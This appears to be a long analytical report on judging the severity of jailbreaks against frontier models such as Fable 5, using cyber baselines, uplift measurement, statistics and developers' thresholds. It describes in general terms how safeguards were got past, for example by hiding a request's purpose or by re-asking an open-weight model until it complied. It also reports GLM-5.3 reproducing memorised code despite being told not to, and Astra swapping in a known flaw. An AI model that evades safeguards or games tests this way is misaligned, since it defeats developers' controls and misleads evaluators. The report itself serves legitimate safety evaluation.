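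AISI warned against concluding from its two tests that Fable 5 was a harder target than GPT-5.5, even though six hours yielded everything from GPT-5.5 and more than two days yielded only part of an attack on Fable 5. The Fable 5 results were interim, came from a compressed testing period and required substantial changes to AISI's methods for long tasks. AISI said the time and effort involved therefore didn't measure the relative robustness of Fable 5's safeguards and weren't directly comparable with its tests of other models.

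The warning applies to most figures of this kind. "Six hours" depends on who was attacking, what they had learned from earlier models and which requests counted as success. The two tests support only the more modest claim that skilled testers got something forbidden out of both models within a day's work.

### What a narrow bypass says about broader ones

Officials who hear of a narrow jailbreak may reasonably fear that a broad one will soon follow, and sometimes it does. AISI's attack on Fable 5 began with single answers and extended to longer tasks within days.

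How much a narrow bypass should worry a reviewer depends on how often such bypasses turn up even when the safeguards are sound. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's safeguards are weak enough for a capable team to find a universal jailbreak within a week. Someone then gets the model to do a harmless task from the safety margin. This happens to nearly every model, say 95% of those with weak safeguards and 90% of those with strong ones. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's estimate should rise only from 20% to about 21%:

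0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.21

Now suppose the bypass produces working ransomware, which happens with 60% of weak systems but only 10% of strong ones. The estimate should rise to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the two cases differ because a bypass is informative to the extent that good safeguards would have prevented it.

A large safety margin makes harmless bypasses more common because it blocks more harmless requests. ALICE's results fit this pattern well, with erratic blocking at the edge and no success on the tasks that mattered. This is also why Anthropic classes such bypasses as minor.

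That argument assumes that a jailbreak unlocks only requests near the edge of what the model refuses, leaving the truly dangerous ones blocked. A technique that hides a request's purpose could work just as well on a dangerous request as on a harmless one, in which case a wide safety margin would offer little protection. It therefore mattered a great deal whether the technique in the Amazon report worked only for code repair. A reviewer can test this by trying the technique on prohibited tasks under controlled conditions. If it fails on all of them after a serious effort, it probably unlocks only requests near that edge.

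A narrow bypass would also be fair evidence of a general weakness if the technique works on new tasks with little change, or if several narrow techniques can be combined into a complete attack. The same is true if the developer finds that the classifier missed the request for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a kind of input it handles badly. Speed is weaker evidence, for the reasons AISI gave.

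Reviewers also shouldn't start by assuming that no universal jailbreak exists. Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS write in AI Frontiers that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. They also mention one that obtained help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers should therefore already suspect that many models have a universal jailbreak, and a narrow bypass adds little to that suspicion. It is more useful to learn what resources an attacker would need for a broad jailbreak and whether the developer would notice in time.

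On 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. For the next version, Fable 5.1, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The later statement doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, which could fall short of that grade if, for instance, it were very hard to use.

### Who receives the reports

Amazon's researchers had two options that most people who discover a jailbreak lack: they could take their finding straight to Anthropic, and their chief executive could mention it to the White House.

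Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that the existing channels for reporting jailbreaks are inadequate, and the problems they describe affect whether anyone can reproduce a result. OpenAI and Anthropic run paid programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to be accepted and sign non-disclosure agreements. The agreements can stop a researcher from showing the evidence to a government or warning another company whose model has the same weakness. The developer grades the report against criteria the researcher hasn't seen. A second reviewer can't check the grade without the prompts and outputs, which the agreement keeps secret.

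Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to explain a method. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

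Researchers may break a company's terms of use just by testing for harmful output, and the legal protections for ordinary security research may not cover them. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence later.

Both writers work in this field and would benefit from better channels, and much of their evidence is personal experience. But their central complaint doesn't depend on that evidence. A developer that judges the severity of a flaw in its own product has an obvious conflict of interest, even if it judges honestly.

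The channel Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the June order is considerably better. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies about it, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the channel doesn't pay, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed. They suspect the difference is due more to outside pressure than to the size of the risk.

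They want developers to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Non-disclosure agreements would still protect the prompts and harmful outputs, but would allow reports to governments and other affected developers. In the longer run, they propose a clearing house to receive reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company at once. It would be based on CERT/CC, a US coordination centre that has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

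University researchers took a step in this direction in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. Developers don't have to take part. A clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal, so it would need to limit who could see the prompts while still letting enough people rerun them.

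## Comparing the output with what attackers already have

A reviewer who has reproduced a jailbreak still has to find out whether an attacker could have got the same output another way. The reviewer can test this by giving the same task to whatever else the attacker might use, with the same prompts, time and budget, and comparing the results.

Attackers already have many alternatives to a jailbroken model. Anthropic's draft severity scale mentions scanners, which check software for known flaws; fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks; public exploit kits; and other models. The Frontier Model Forum's draft also counts criminal services. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. This help gains an attacker little, because black-market sites already sell such attacks.

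| Comparator | What a match suggests | Why a match can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies' public models | The model under review isn't the only product that can do the task | The rival's safeguards may stop an attacker from getting the same answer |
| Open-weight models | Nobody can withdraw the ability any more | The model may be recalling a known flaw, not finding it |
| Scanners and fuzzers | The attacker doesn't need AI for this step | The tool may flag the flaw without showing how to use it |
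| A competent person | The model saves time but doesn't supply a missing skill | Few attackers can spare an expert for weeks |

### Making the comparison fair

Differences in set-up can change the result. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete by the hours a human expert would need. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the small units of text that models process) and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A reviewer who gave the jailbroken model a much larger budget than its rivals would mostly be measuring the effect of the budget.

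A model's results also depend on the software it runs in. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes a test by their security company, Hacktron, in which eight models searched a web application's code for 15 vulnerabilities that its developers had since fixed. The models had no internet access, and the fixes came out after their training ended, so they couldn't have seen the answers. GPT-5.5 scored 89%, weighted by severity, in Hacktron's software but only 49% in OpenAI's coding tool. The gap may differ elsewhere, because Hacktron sells that software and tested only one fairly small application, but it is wider than many of the gaps between models in the same test.

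A model can also produce a false match by reproducing code from memory. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, told the Chinese model GLM-5.3 not to do this, but the model did it anyway. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Remembered code is just as useful to an attacker who wants that particular code, but it gives a reviewer poor evidence that the model could find a flaw nobody has written about yet.

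A comparison with what a person could do needs to include how long the person would take. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for one of its simulated attacks on a company network, so saying that a person could do it, though true, leaves out most of what an attacker would gain. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, and cost $20.40. Anthropic's severity scale also takes account of savings in expertise, time or resources, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

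### Anthropic's test of the Amazon findings

Anthropic gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models. On 30 June, it said that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and named its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

For the one vulnerability that Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit, every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. It named eight:

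- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

If the test was sound, nothing in the reported outputs was unique to Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 is the most important model on the list because anyone can download it and no government can recall it. Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest line of models, so its success suggests that the exploit was easy.

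Because the task is easy enough for all eight models, the comparison also can't show whether Fable 5 is better at hard ones. It probably is, at least without its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. To find out whether Amazon's technique gave access to those stronger abilities, someone would have to try it on tasks that the comparison models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but the eight-model comparison can't show this for tasks outside Amazon's report.

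Anthropic also didn't publish its prompts, the number of attempts or the budget for each model. The prompts matter because a flaw is much easier to find with a hint. The question "Does this order form accept negative quantities?" reveals the bakery's flaw, but a model told to "fix this code" has to find it. If Anthropic pointed the other models to the right lines, their success shows that they could recognise the flaws, not that they would have found them unaided. If it counted one success in fifty tries as a match, the weaker models would be much less useful to an attacker than the announcement implies.

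In Hacktron's tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 both matched Fable 5 on Amazon's flaws. But when they had to search a real application unaided, using the same software, GPT-5.5 found 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities and Kimi found six. Fable 5 also had some help, because the Amazon researchers gave it code they knew was vulnerable, whereas an attacker searching a million lines of unfamiliar code wouldn't know whether it contained a vulnerability.

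### Looking for an independent check

Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, at a time when it wanted the controls lifted. CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't report in its account that CAISI repeated the comparison. No outside group appears to have published a replication, and few could attempt one without Amazon's report.

About 100 security professionals agreed with Anthropic in an open letter, which argued that the company's most capable models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the letter said that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the findings. The signatories use these models at work, so their opinion deserves some weight. But neither CyberScoop nor Kahn describes a test behind the claim,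 and Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote at Luta Security that her colleagues hadn't yet read the report. Moussouris had read it, and she repeated in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that other frontier models would find the same bugs, again without a test. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also accepted Anthropic's assessment, but acknowledged very limited knowledge of the details.

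Anthropic's result is still likely to be right within the limits of its test, because Amazon and the government both helped review the evidence and could have exposed a false claim. A more plausible problem is that the test favoured the weaker models. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing the prompts and the code in which Amazon's researchers planted flaws. Publication should add little risk, because nobody runs that code in a real product and the phrase that got past the safeguards is already public.

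### Whether a rival's safeguards count

Anthropic doesn't say whether it tested GPT-5.5 with the strict safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public version. If it did, an ordinary user could have obtained the same help from OpenAI. If it used a version with fewer restrictions, an attacker might have needed a second jailbreak to get that help.

Reviewers can avoid the problem by comparing what an attacker gets from jailbreaking Fable 5 with what the same effort would yield elsewhere. If GPT-5.5 has a jailbreak that takes as little effort and covers the same task, its unlocked ability belongs in the baseline. A secret jailbreak that took specialists several days doesn't put that ability within reach of most criminals.

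For open-weight models the distinction nearly disappears. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused its cyber tasks but complied after being asked again a few times. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has some safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but Irregular also reported no refusals from GLM-5.3 on its offensive tasks. A reviewer can reasonably assume that an attacker can use all of an open-weight model's capabilities.

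### When one rival makes something "widely available"

Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 depends on whether other widely available models can find the same vulnerability, so it is unclear how the policy applies to a vulnerability that only one other product can find.

By May 2026, two companies had models with similar hacking abilities, but those abilities were hardly available to the public. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected rivals to need six to 18 months to match the model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported the following month that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. At the time, only about 40 organisations could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offered a less restricted GPT-5.5 only to vetted defenders.

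Counting a single rival as an existing alternative also lets two companies use each other's models as an excuse. If only those two models could do something, each company could truthfully point to the other's product, and a reviewer who assessed the models one at a time would find no gain from either. An ability that exists only in two guarded products is much scarcer than one in a free download, so reviewers should ask who can actually get the alternative, what it costs them and whether anyone could still withdraw it.

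### How far behind the open-weight models are

The baseline is at least as high as what open-weight models can do, and several groups have measured how far these models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 on short, specific tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where models attempt a whole attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the same model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) gives an estimate for GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* quotes another from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

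| Measured by | Open-weight model | Distance behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months (level with Opus 4.5) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months (similar to Opus 4.6) |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. It also depends heavily on the task. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Fable 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. It completed only three of Irregular's 13 long attack scenarios, while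 GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. A reviewer should therefore use the gap for the kind of task demonstrated, which may be close to zero for finding flaws in source code.

GLM-5.2 came out four days after the June order, with the hacking ability of a closed model from February. Attackers could then download a model that did roughly what Amazon had reported, but not one that matched Mythos at building exploits. By the end of August, they could download one that came close to Mythos Preview at building them. Officials who feared the harder abilities in June were worried about something that was still scarce, but it stayed scarce for only a few more months.

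### How the same output changes with its date

Log4Shell was a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs used. It let outsiders run their own code on a server by getting the server to log a particular piece of text. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that finds the flaw in December 2021 is more severe than one that finds it today, although the model does the same thing each time. Today's jailbreak is at the bottom of the scale because every scanner now detects the flaw.

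Real flaws also go through a stage when they are no longer secret but not every scanner finds them. Developers often publish a repair before users receive it, and an attacker can study the repair to work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The flaws were public, but most people's browsers were still vulnerable, so a reviewer would be wrong to dismiss such an exploit because the flaw was "already known".

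But GLM-5.3's success changes the baseline for other models. If a jailbroken Fable 5 had done the same thing in June, before GLM-5.3 existed, it might have given attackers something new, but in December it would give them little that they couldn't buy for $1,000. Any finding about capability gain therefore needs a date and a list of the alternatives the reviewer tried.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

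All these comparisons are based on marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, uses this idea to discuss whether developers should release their models' parameters. It argues that a critic has to show that a model helps someone do harm more than existing tools such as web search do, after allowing for existing defences. If it were enough to show that a model could help, almost any useful technology would look dangerous.

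Two weeks after the June order, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued similarly that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier. AISI's measurements put the gap at four to seven months, which doesn't quite support this. AISI considers those months valuable because defenders with the best closed models can fix software before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The argument that attackers will have a capability within months is weaker than the argument that they already have it. Whether either justifies leaving a model unrestricted also depends on how much harm a restriction would do.

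The best reply to the marginal-risk argument is that many small increases can add up to a large one. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a new model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a model from four months earlier (2^(4/4.7)). If models came out every four months, a reviewer who objected only when task length had at least doubled since the previous model would approve every release, although task length would grow nearly sixfold within a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since outperformed that trend.

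Defenders get better tools as well, so a sixfold increase in task length doesn't imply a sixfold increase in harm. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an ability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. But a comparison with last month's models can't show whether defenders are keeping up with attackers.

A reviewer can deal with this by keeping two baselines. The first is the best alternatives available on the day of the assessment, and it should be used to decide what a particular jailbreak adds. The second stays fixed, for example at what attackers could do in January 2026, and shows how far their abilities have grown since then. Amazon's findings would probably score close to zero against the first baseline and might score higher against the second, but the whole industry would have caused that increase, and restricting one company's model would do little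 to reverse it.

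## Measuring uplift and deciding how much is enough

Once a reviewer has set a baseline, they can measure uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the jailbroken model than at that baseline. An attacker may succeed more often, finish sooner, spend less or need less skill, and a jailbreak can greatly improve one of these without changing the others. A team that already writes a certain kind of exploit in a month won't succeed more often with a model that writes it in an afternoon, but it can attack many more targets.

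OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs to find flaws, develop reliable exploits, link the steps of an attack and keep an intrusion going.

### Success, time, cost and skill

Success rates are the easiest to measure. Time is harder because trials usually have a deadline that some participants miss. Suppose five people try to write an exploit in 30 minutes without a model. Two finish, after 20 and 25 minutes, and three run out of time. With the model, the same five finish after 15, 18, 27, 28 and 29 minutes. Everyone got faster, but the average time among those who finished rose from 22.5 minutes to 23.4, so a reviewer who ignored the people who ran out of time would wrongly conclude that the model slowed people down.

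When a test has no human participants, testers often rate tasks by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does this, but warns that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time, yet easily complete others that people find hard. A model that can do a 10-hour task therefore hasn't necessarily saved anyone 10 hours.

Cost depends on the failures as well as the successes:

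cost per working exploit = (cost of developing the jailbreak ÷ number of exploits) + (cost per attempt ÷ success rate)

If an attempt costs $50 and one in ten works, each working exploit costs $500 in attempts on average. If a specialist also spent $20,000 worth of time creating the jailbreak, the first exploit costs $20,500, but the average over a thousand exploits is $520. If the model's developer blocks the jailbreak within days, the attacker may never recover the cost of creating it. The cost per attempt should include any human labour during the attempt, which is often the largest part.

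Reviewers should test novices and experts separately, because the same jailbreak can affect the two groups differently. For example, a jailbreak might raise the success rate of 1,000 novices from 1% to 3%, and that of ten expert teams from 60% to 80%. The novices' rate would triple, adding 20 successful attacks, while the experts' rate would rise by a third, adding two. But if an expert attack does 20 times as much damage as a novice one, the experts' gain would cause twice as much additional harm.

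OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists lower barriers to entry and greater impact as ways a model could enable large attacks. Most companies' thresholds focus on the first. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

### Between the best alternative and the unrestricted model

A jailbroken model's performance usually falls between two bounds. The lower bound is the best alternative the attacker already has, and the upper bound is the same model with its safeguards off. If B is the score of the best alternative, J that of the jailbroken model and M that of the unrestricted model, the share of the possible gain that the jailbreak unlocks is:

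(J − B) ÷ (M − B)

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gives scores that can serve as bounds for June 2026. It compares Mythos 5, which is Fable 5's underlying model with the safeguards off, with Opus 4.8, one of the strongest alternatives at the time. The scores come from four benchmarks:

- **CyberGym** describes a known vulnerability in open-source software and asks the model to reproduce it. It has 1,507 tasks, and each model gets one try at each.
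- **OSS-Fuzz**, Anthropic's own test, gives the model fully patched open-source software and no clues. The model has to find a flaw and exploit it as far as it can. A crash earns the lowest grade. The next grade requires a "write primitive", which means that the attacker can write data into memory the program should protect.
- **ExploitBench** uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the vulnerable software and the patch that repaired it, and the score is the share of the 16 steps towards full control that it completes.
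- **The Firefox test** gives the model 50 kinds of crash that an earlier Claude model had found. It has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw | 78.1% | 83.8% | 5.7 |
| OSS-Fuzz: cause a crash or better | 61.5% | 80.0% | 18.5 |
| OSS-Fuzz: reach a write primitive or better | 18.2% | 32.4% | 14.2 |
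| ExploitBench: steps completed | 40% | 78% | 38 |
| Firefox: full working exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% | 79.6 |

Fable 5 without safeguards is slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws and far better at building exploits. On CyberGym, a jailbreak that removed every safeguard would have taken an attacker only 5.7 points beyond Opus 4.8. On the Firefox test, it could have added almost 80 points. A jailbroken Fable 5 that scored 12% on the Firefox test would have given an attacker about 4% of the possible gain, and one that scored 30% would have given about 27%.

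Amazon's researchers reportedly used the technique mostly to find and repair flaws, and the two models were fairly close on those tasks. The Firefox tasks, which Opus 4.8 usually fails, would have better tested whether the technique gave access to Mythos 5's unusual capabilities.

Both bounds need care. The lower one was out of date by the end of August, after GLM-5.3 came out. Opus 4.8's scores come from tests without safeguards, so an attacker could match them only by getting past Opus 4.8's own, weaker safeguards.

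The upper bound holds only for a particular set-up. On ExploitBench, telling Mythos 5 to keep going when it stopped early raised its average from 10.44 steps to 10.75. An attacker with better software or a larger budget might do better than the developer. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Published scores from different companies can be misleading too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78% for Mythos 5, but OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts took over the program, whereas Anthropic's percentage uses three attempts per flaw. OpenAI also suspects that memory of published flaws inflated Astra's score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test on 20 more recent flaws, in which Astra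 still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Easy benchmarks eventually become useless for measuring uplift. If the best alternative already scores 97%, even a complete jailbreak can add at most three percentage points. Anthropic has stopped running the Cybench benchmark for roughly this reason, and OpenAI has retired two of its own cyber tests.

### Testing models, testing people and adding up costs

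Fixed tasks like these are easy to repeat, and their results are hard to dispute because a program can check whether the exploit worked. A reviewer can run the same set on the alternative and on the jailbroken model, and the developer can run it on the unrestricted one. But benchmarks specify exactly what to attack, which a real attacker has to work out, and they don't show what a particular kind of person could do with the model's help.

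Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how they do. For a jailbreak, the comparison group should have the best alternative model as well as ordinary tools. If it has only a search engine, researchers will measure the value of AI in general and wrongly attribute all of it to the jailbreak.

Biology has better examples of such trials than cybersecurity. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared experts, novices without AI, novices with AI and the models working alone on computer-based tasks. Testing the models alone is especially useful in cybersecurity, where a model can often carry out a whole task itself. If the model does as well alone as it does with a novice, the attacker needs hardly any skill.

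Few comparable trials of cyberattacks appear to exist. Two studies from 2026 are related, but neither measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) studies defence. Participants have 30 minutes to repair vulnerable code from real projects, without being told what the flaw is or where. Each person does two tasks by hand and two with an AI assistant, and can use the web for all four. Across the group, some participants do each task by hand and others do it with the assistant. The design is worth borrowing because it compares people with themselves, so a few unusually talented participants can't skew the result. A version for jailbreaks would have participants use the best alternative model instead of working by hand, and write exploits on isolated machines instead of repairing code.

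*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is closer to offence but has only one main participant. A novice used an AI hacking tool on a reconstructed version of a security contest, and the researchers compared the results with those of the previous year's 29 contestants. The novice also practised on other challenges during the study, which ran for almost a year. The study can describe in detail how one person learned, but even a very high score could be due to practice or talent rather than the tool, and a poor score wouldn't show that the tool is useless to others.

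No experiment seems to have directly measured how much a jailbroken frontier model helps a novice hacker. A reviewer can still reach a conclusion from tests on models alone, but anyone who says that a jailbreak "lets novices" do something should say whether novices have tried it.

Another approach is to add up what an attack costs at each stage, with and without the model. Google DeepMind proposed a framework of this kind in 2025. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $10,000 goes on choosing and studying the target, $30,000 on the exploit and $60,000 on moving through the network unnoticed. A jailbreak that makes the exploit 90% cheaper saves $27,000, which is substantial but only 27% of the attack's total cost.

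But if the exploit was the only stage the attacker couldn't complete without the model, the jailbreak makes an otherwise impossible attack possible. The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking for these bottlenecks, which differ between attackers. A criminal group with stolen passwords but no programmers may gain a great deal from a model that writes malware, while a team of skilled programmers may gain almost nothing.

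A cost analysis relies on estimates that are hard to verify because attackers don't disclose their costs. It is useful mainly because it makes the reviewer consider which stage of an attack the jailbreak affects and whether that stage was limiting attackers.

### How much a small sample can support

AISI gave GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview the same set of expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% (±8.0) and Mythos Preview 68.6% (±8.7). If the two errors are independent, the 2.8-point difference has an uncertainty of about 11.8 points (√(8.0² + 8.7²)), so the scores don't show which model is better. AISI later found that Mythos 5 matched Mythos Preview but outperformed GPT-5.5, which would be odd if GPT-5.5 were really better than Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 scored only 48.6% in the earlier tests, almost 23 points below GPT-5.5, and that gap is much harder to attribute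 to chance.

Trials with people are usually smaller still. Suppose 20 novices try to write an exploit with a jailbroken model and 20 try with the best free alternative, and six succeed in the first group and two in the second. A headline that the jailbreak tripled novices' success rate would be accurate, but if the jailbroken model were no better than the alternative, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.24).

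The trial was too small to show that the jailbreak is harmless. Its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 43, and a gain of 43 points would be alarming. Researchers would need roughly 60 to 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 30%.

Small samples are also poor evidence that a task can't be done. If none of 20 novices succeeds with the alternative, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate all 20 would fail about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A reporter who says that the task was "impossible before the jailbreak" needs more evidence than 20 failures.

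A small test can be enough to detect a large effect. In an internal OpenAI test of 22 challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.004 for this difference, although the sample is hardly bigger than the one in the hypothetical example.

Running a model many times is cheaper than recruiting more people, but repeated runs can give a false sense of precision. The Firefox test's 250 trials are five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash, and a model that finds one crash easy will probably succeed at it repeatedly. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview on this test by 17.6 points (88.4% to 70.8%). The margin of error on that gap would be about 7 points if all 250 trials were independent, and about 15 if the five attempts at each crash always came out the same way. The model may also abandon its assigned crash for a more promising one, so Mythos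 5's 221 successes aren't 221 separately exploitable flaws.

These statistical concerns matter little for the comparison with Opus 4.8, where the gap is nearly 80 points. Reviewers should worry most about statistics when someone claims a modest gain from a few dozen trials, and most jailbreak reports include fewer trials than that.

### What the developers' thresholds require

AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous cyber ability, which might be used to decide whether a jailbreak is serious. Many refer to zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. The table gives the main thresholds in shortened form. OpenAI's wording for High, Google DeepMind's level and the two consensus thresholds come from the Frontier Model Forum's early 2026 report.

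| Threshold | What the model can do | What a jailbreak would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | The model repeatedly finds and exploits flaws in software people use, without an expert doing the hard parts |
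| OpenAI, Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | New exploits against several well-protected systems, or a complete attack on one, with the safeguards still in place |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A gain over the baseline, together with an estimate of how many attackers would use it and what damage they would do |
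| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Give meaningful technical help to active operations that use known techniques, though people still have to contribute | Useful help with a real operation |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Conduct whole operations by itself, develop new offensive abilities and adapt to stay in the network | A complete operation in which the model responds to obstacles without human help |
| Frontier Model Forum, help for non-experts | Significantly help people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks | Novices succeed at attacks they can't manage with the alternatives |
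| Frontier Model Forum, autonomy | Carry out an attack from start to finish without human intervention | The same, through the jailbreak |

The Google DeepMind entry may not be the company's latest wording. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, reports that in April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels, which prompt assessment and mitigation before a risk becomes critical. OpenAI's definitions may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its framework now that its models are reaching thresholds it mostly drafted in 2023.

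These thresholds describe what a model can do before anyone jailbreaks it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Neither rating forbids release, and OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, which is rated Critical, to the public with safeguards. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1, the lower of its two tiers, but still blocked most of Mythos 5's hacking ability in Fable 5.

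A jailbreak therefore doesn't push a model over a threshold. It can show that the safeguards meant to make the model acceptable don't work, but only if it unlocks the ability that made them necessary. Astra is a Critical model, but a jailbreak that gets it to explain a common programming error isn't evidence that attackers have Critical abilities.

OpenAI's tests of Astra give some idea of what unlocking those abilities would involve. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. Between those dates, its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without being allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the copy they were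 testing lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit. Starting from an ordinary account, Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

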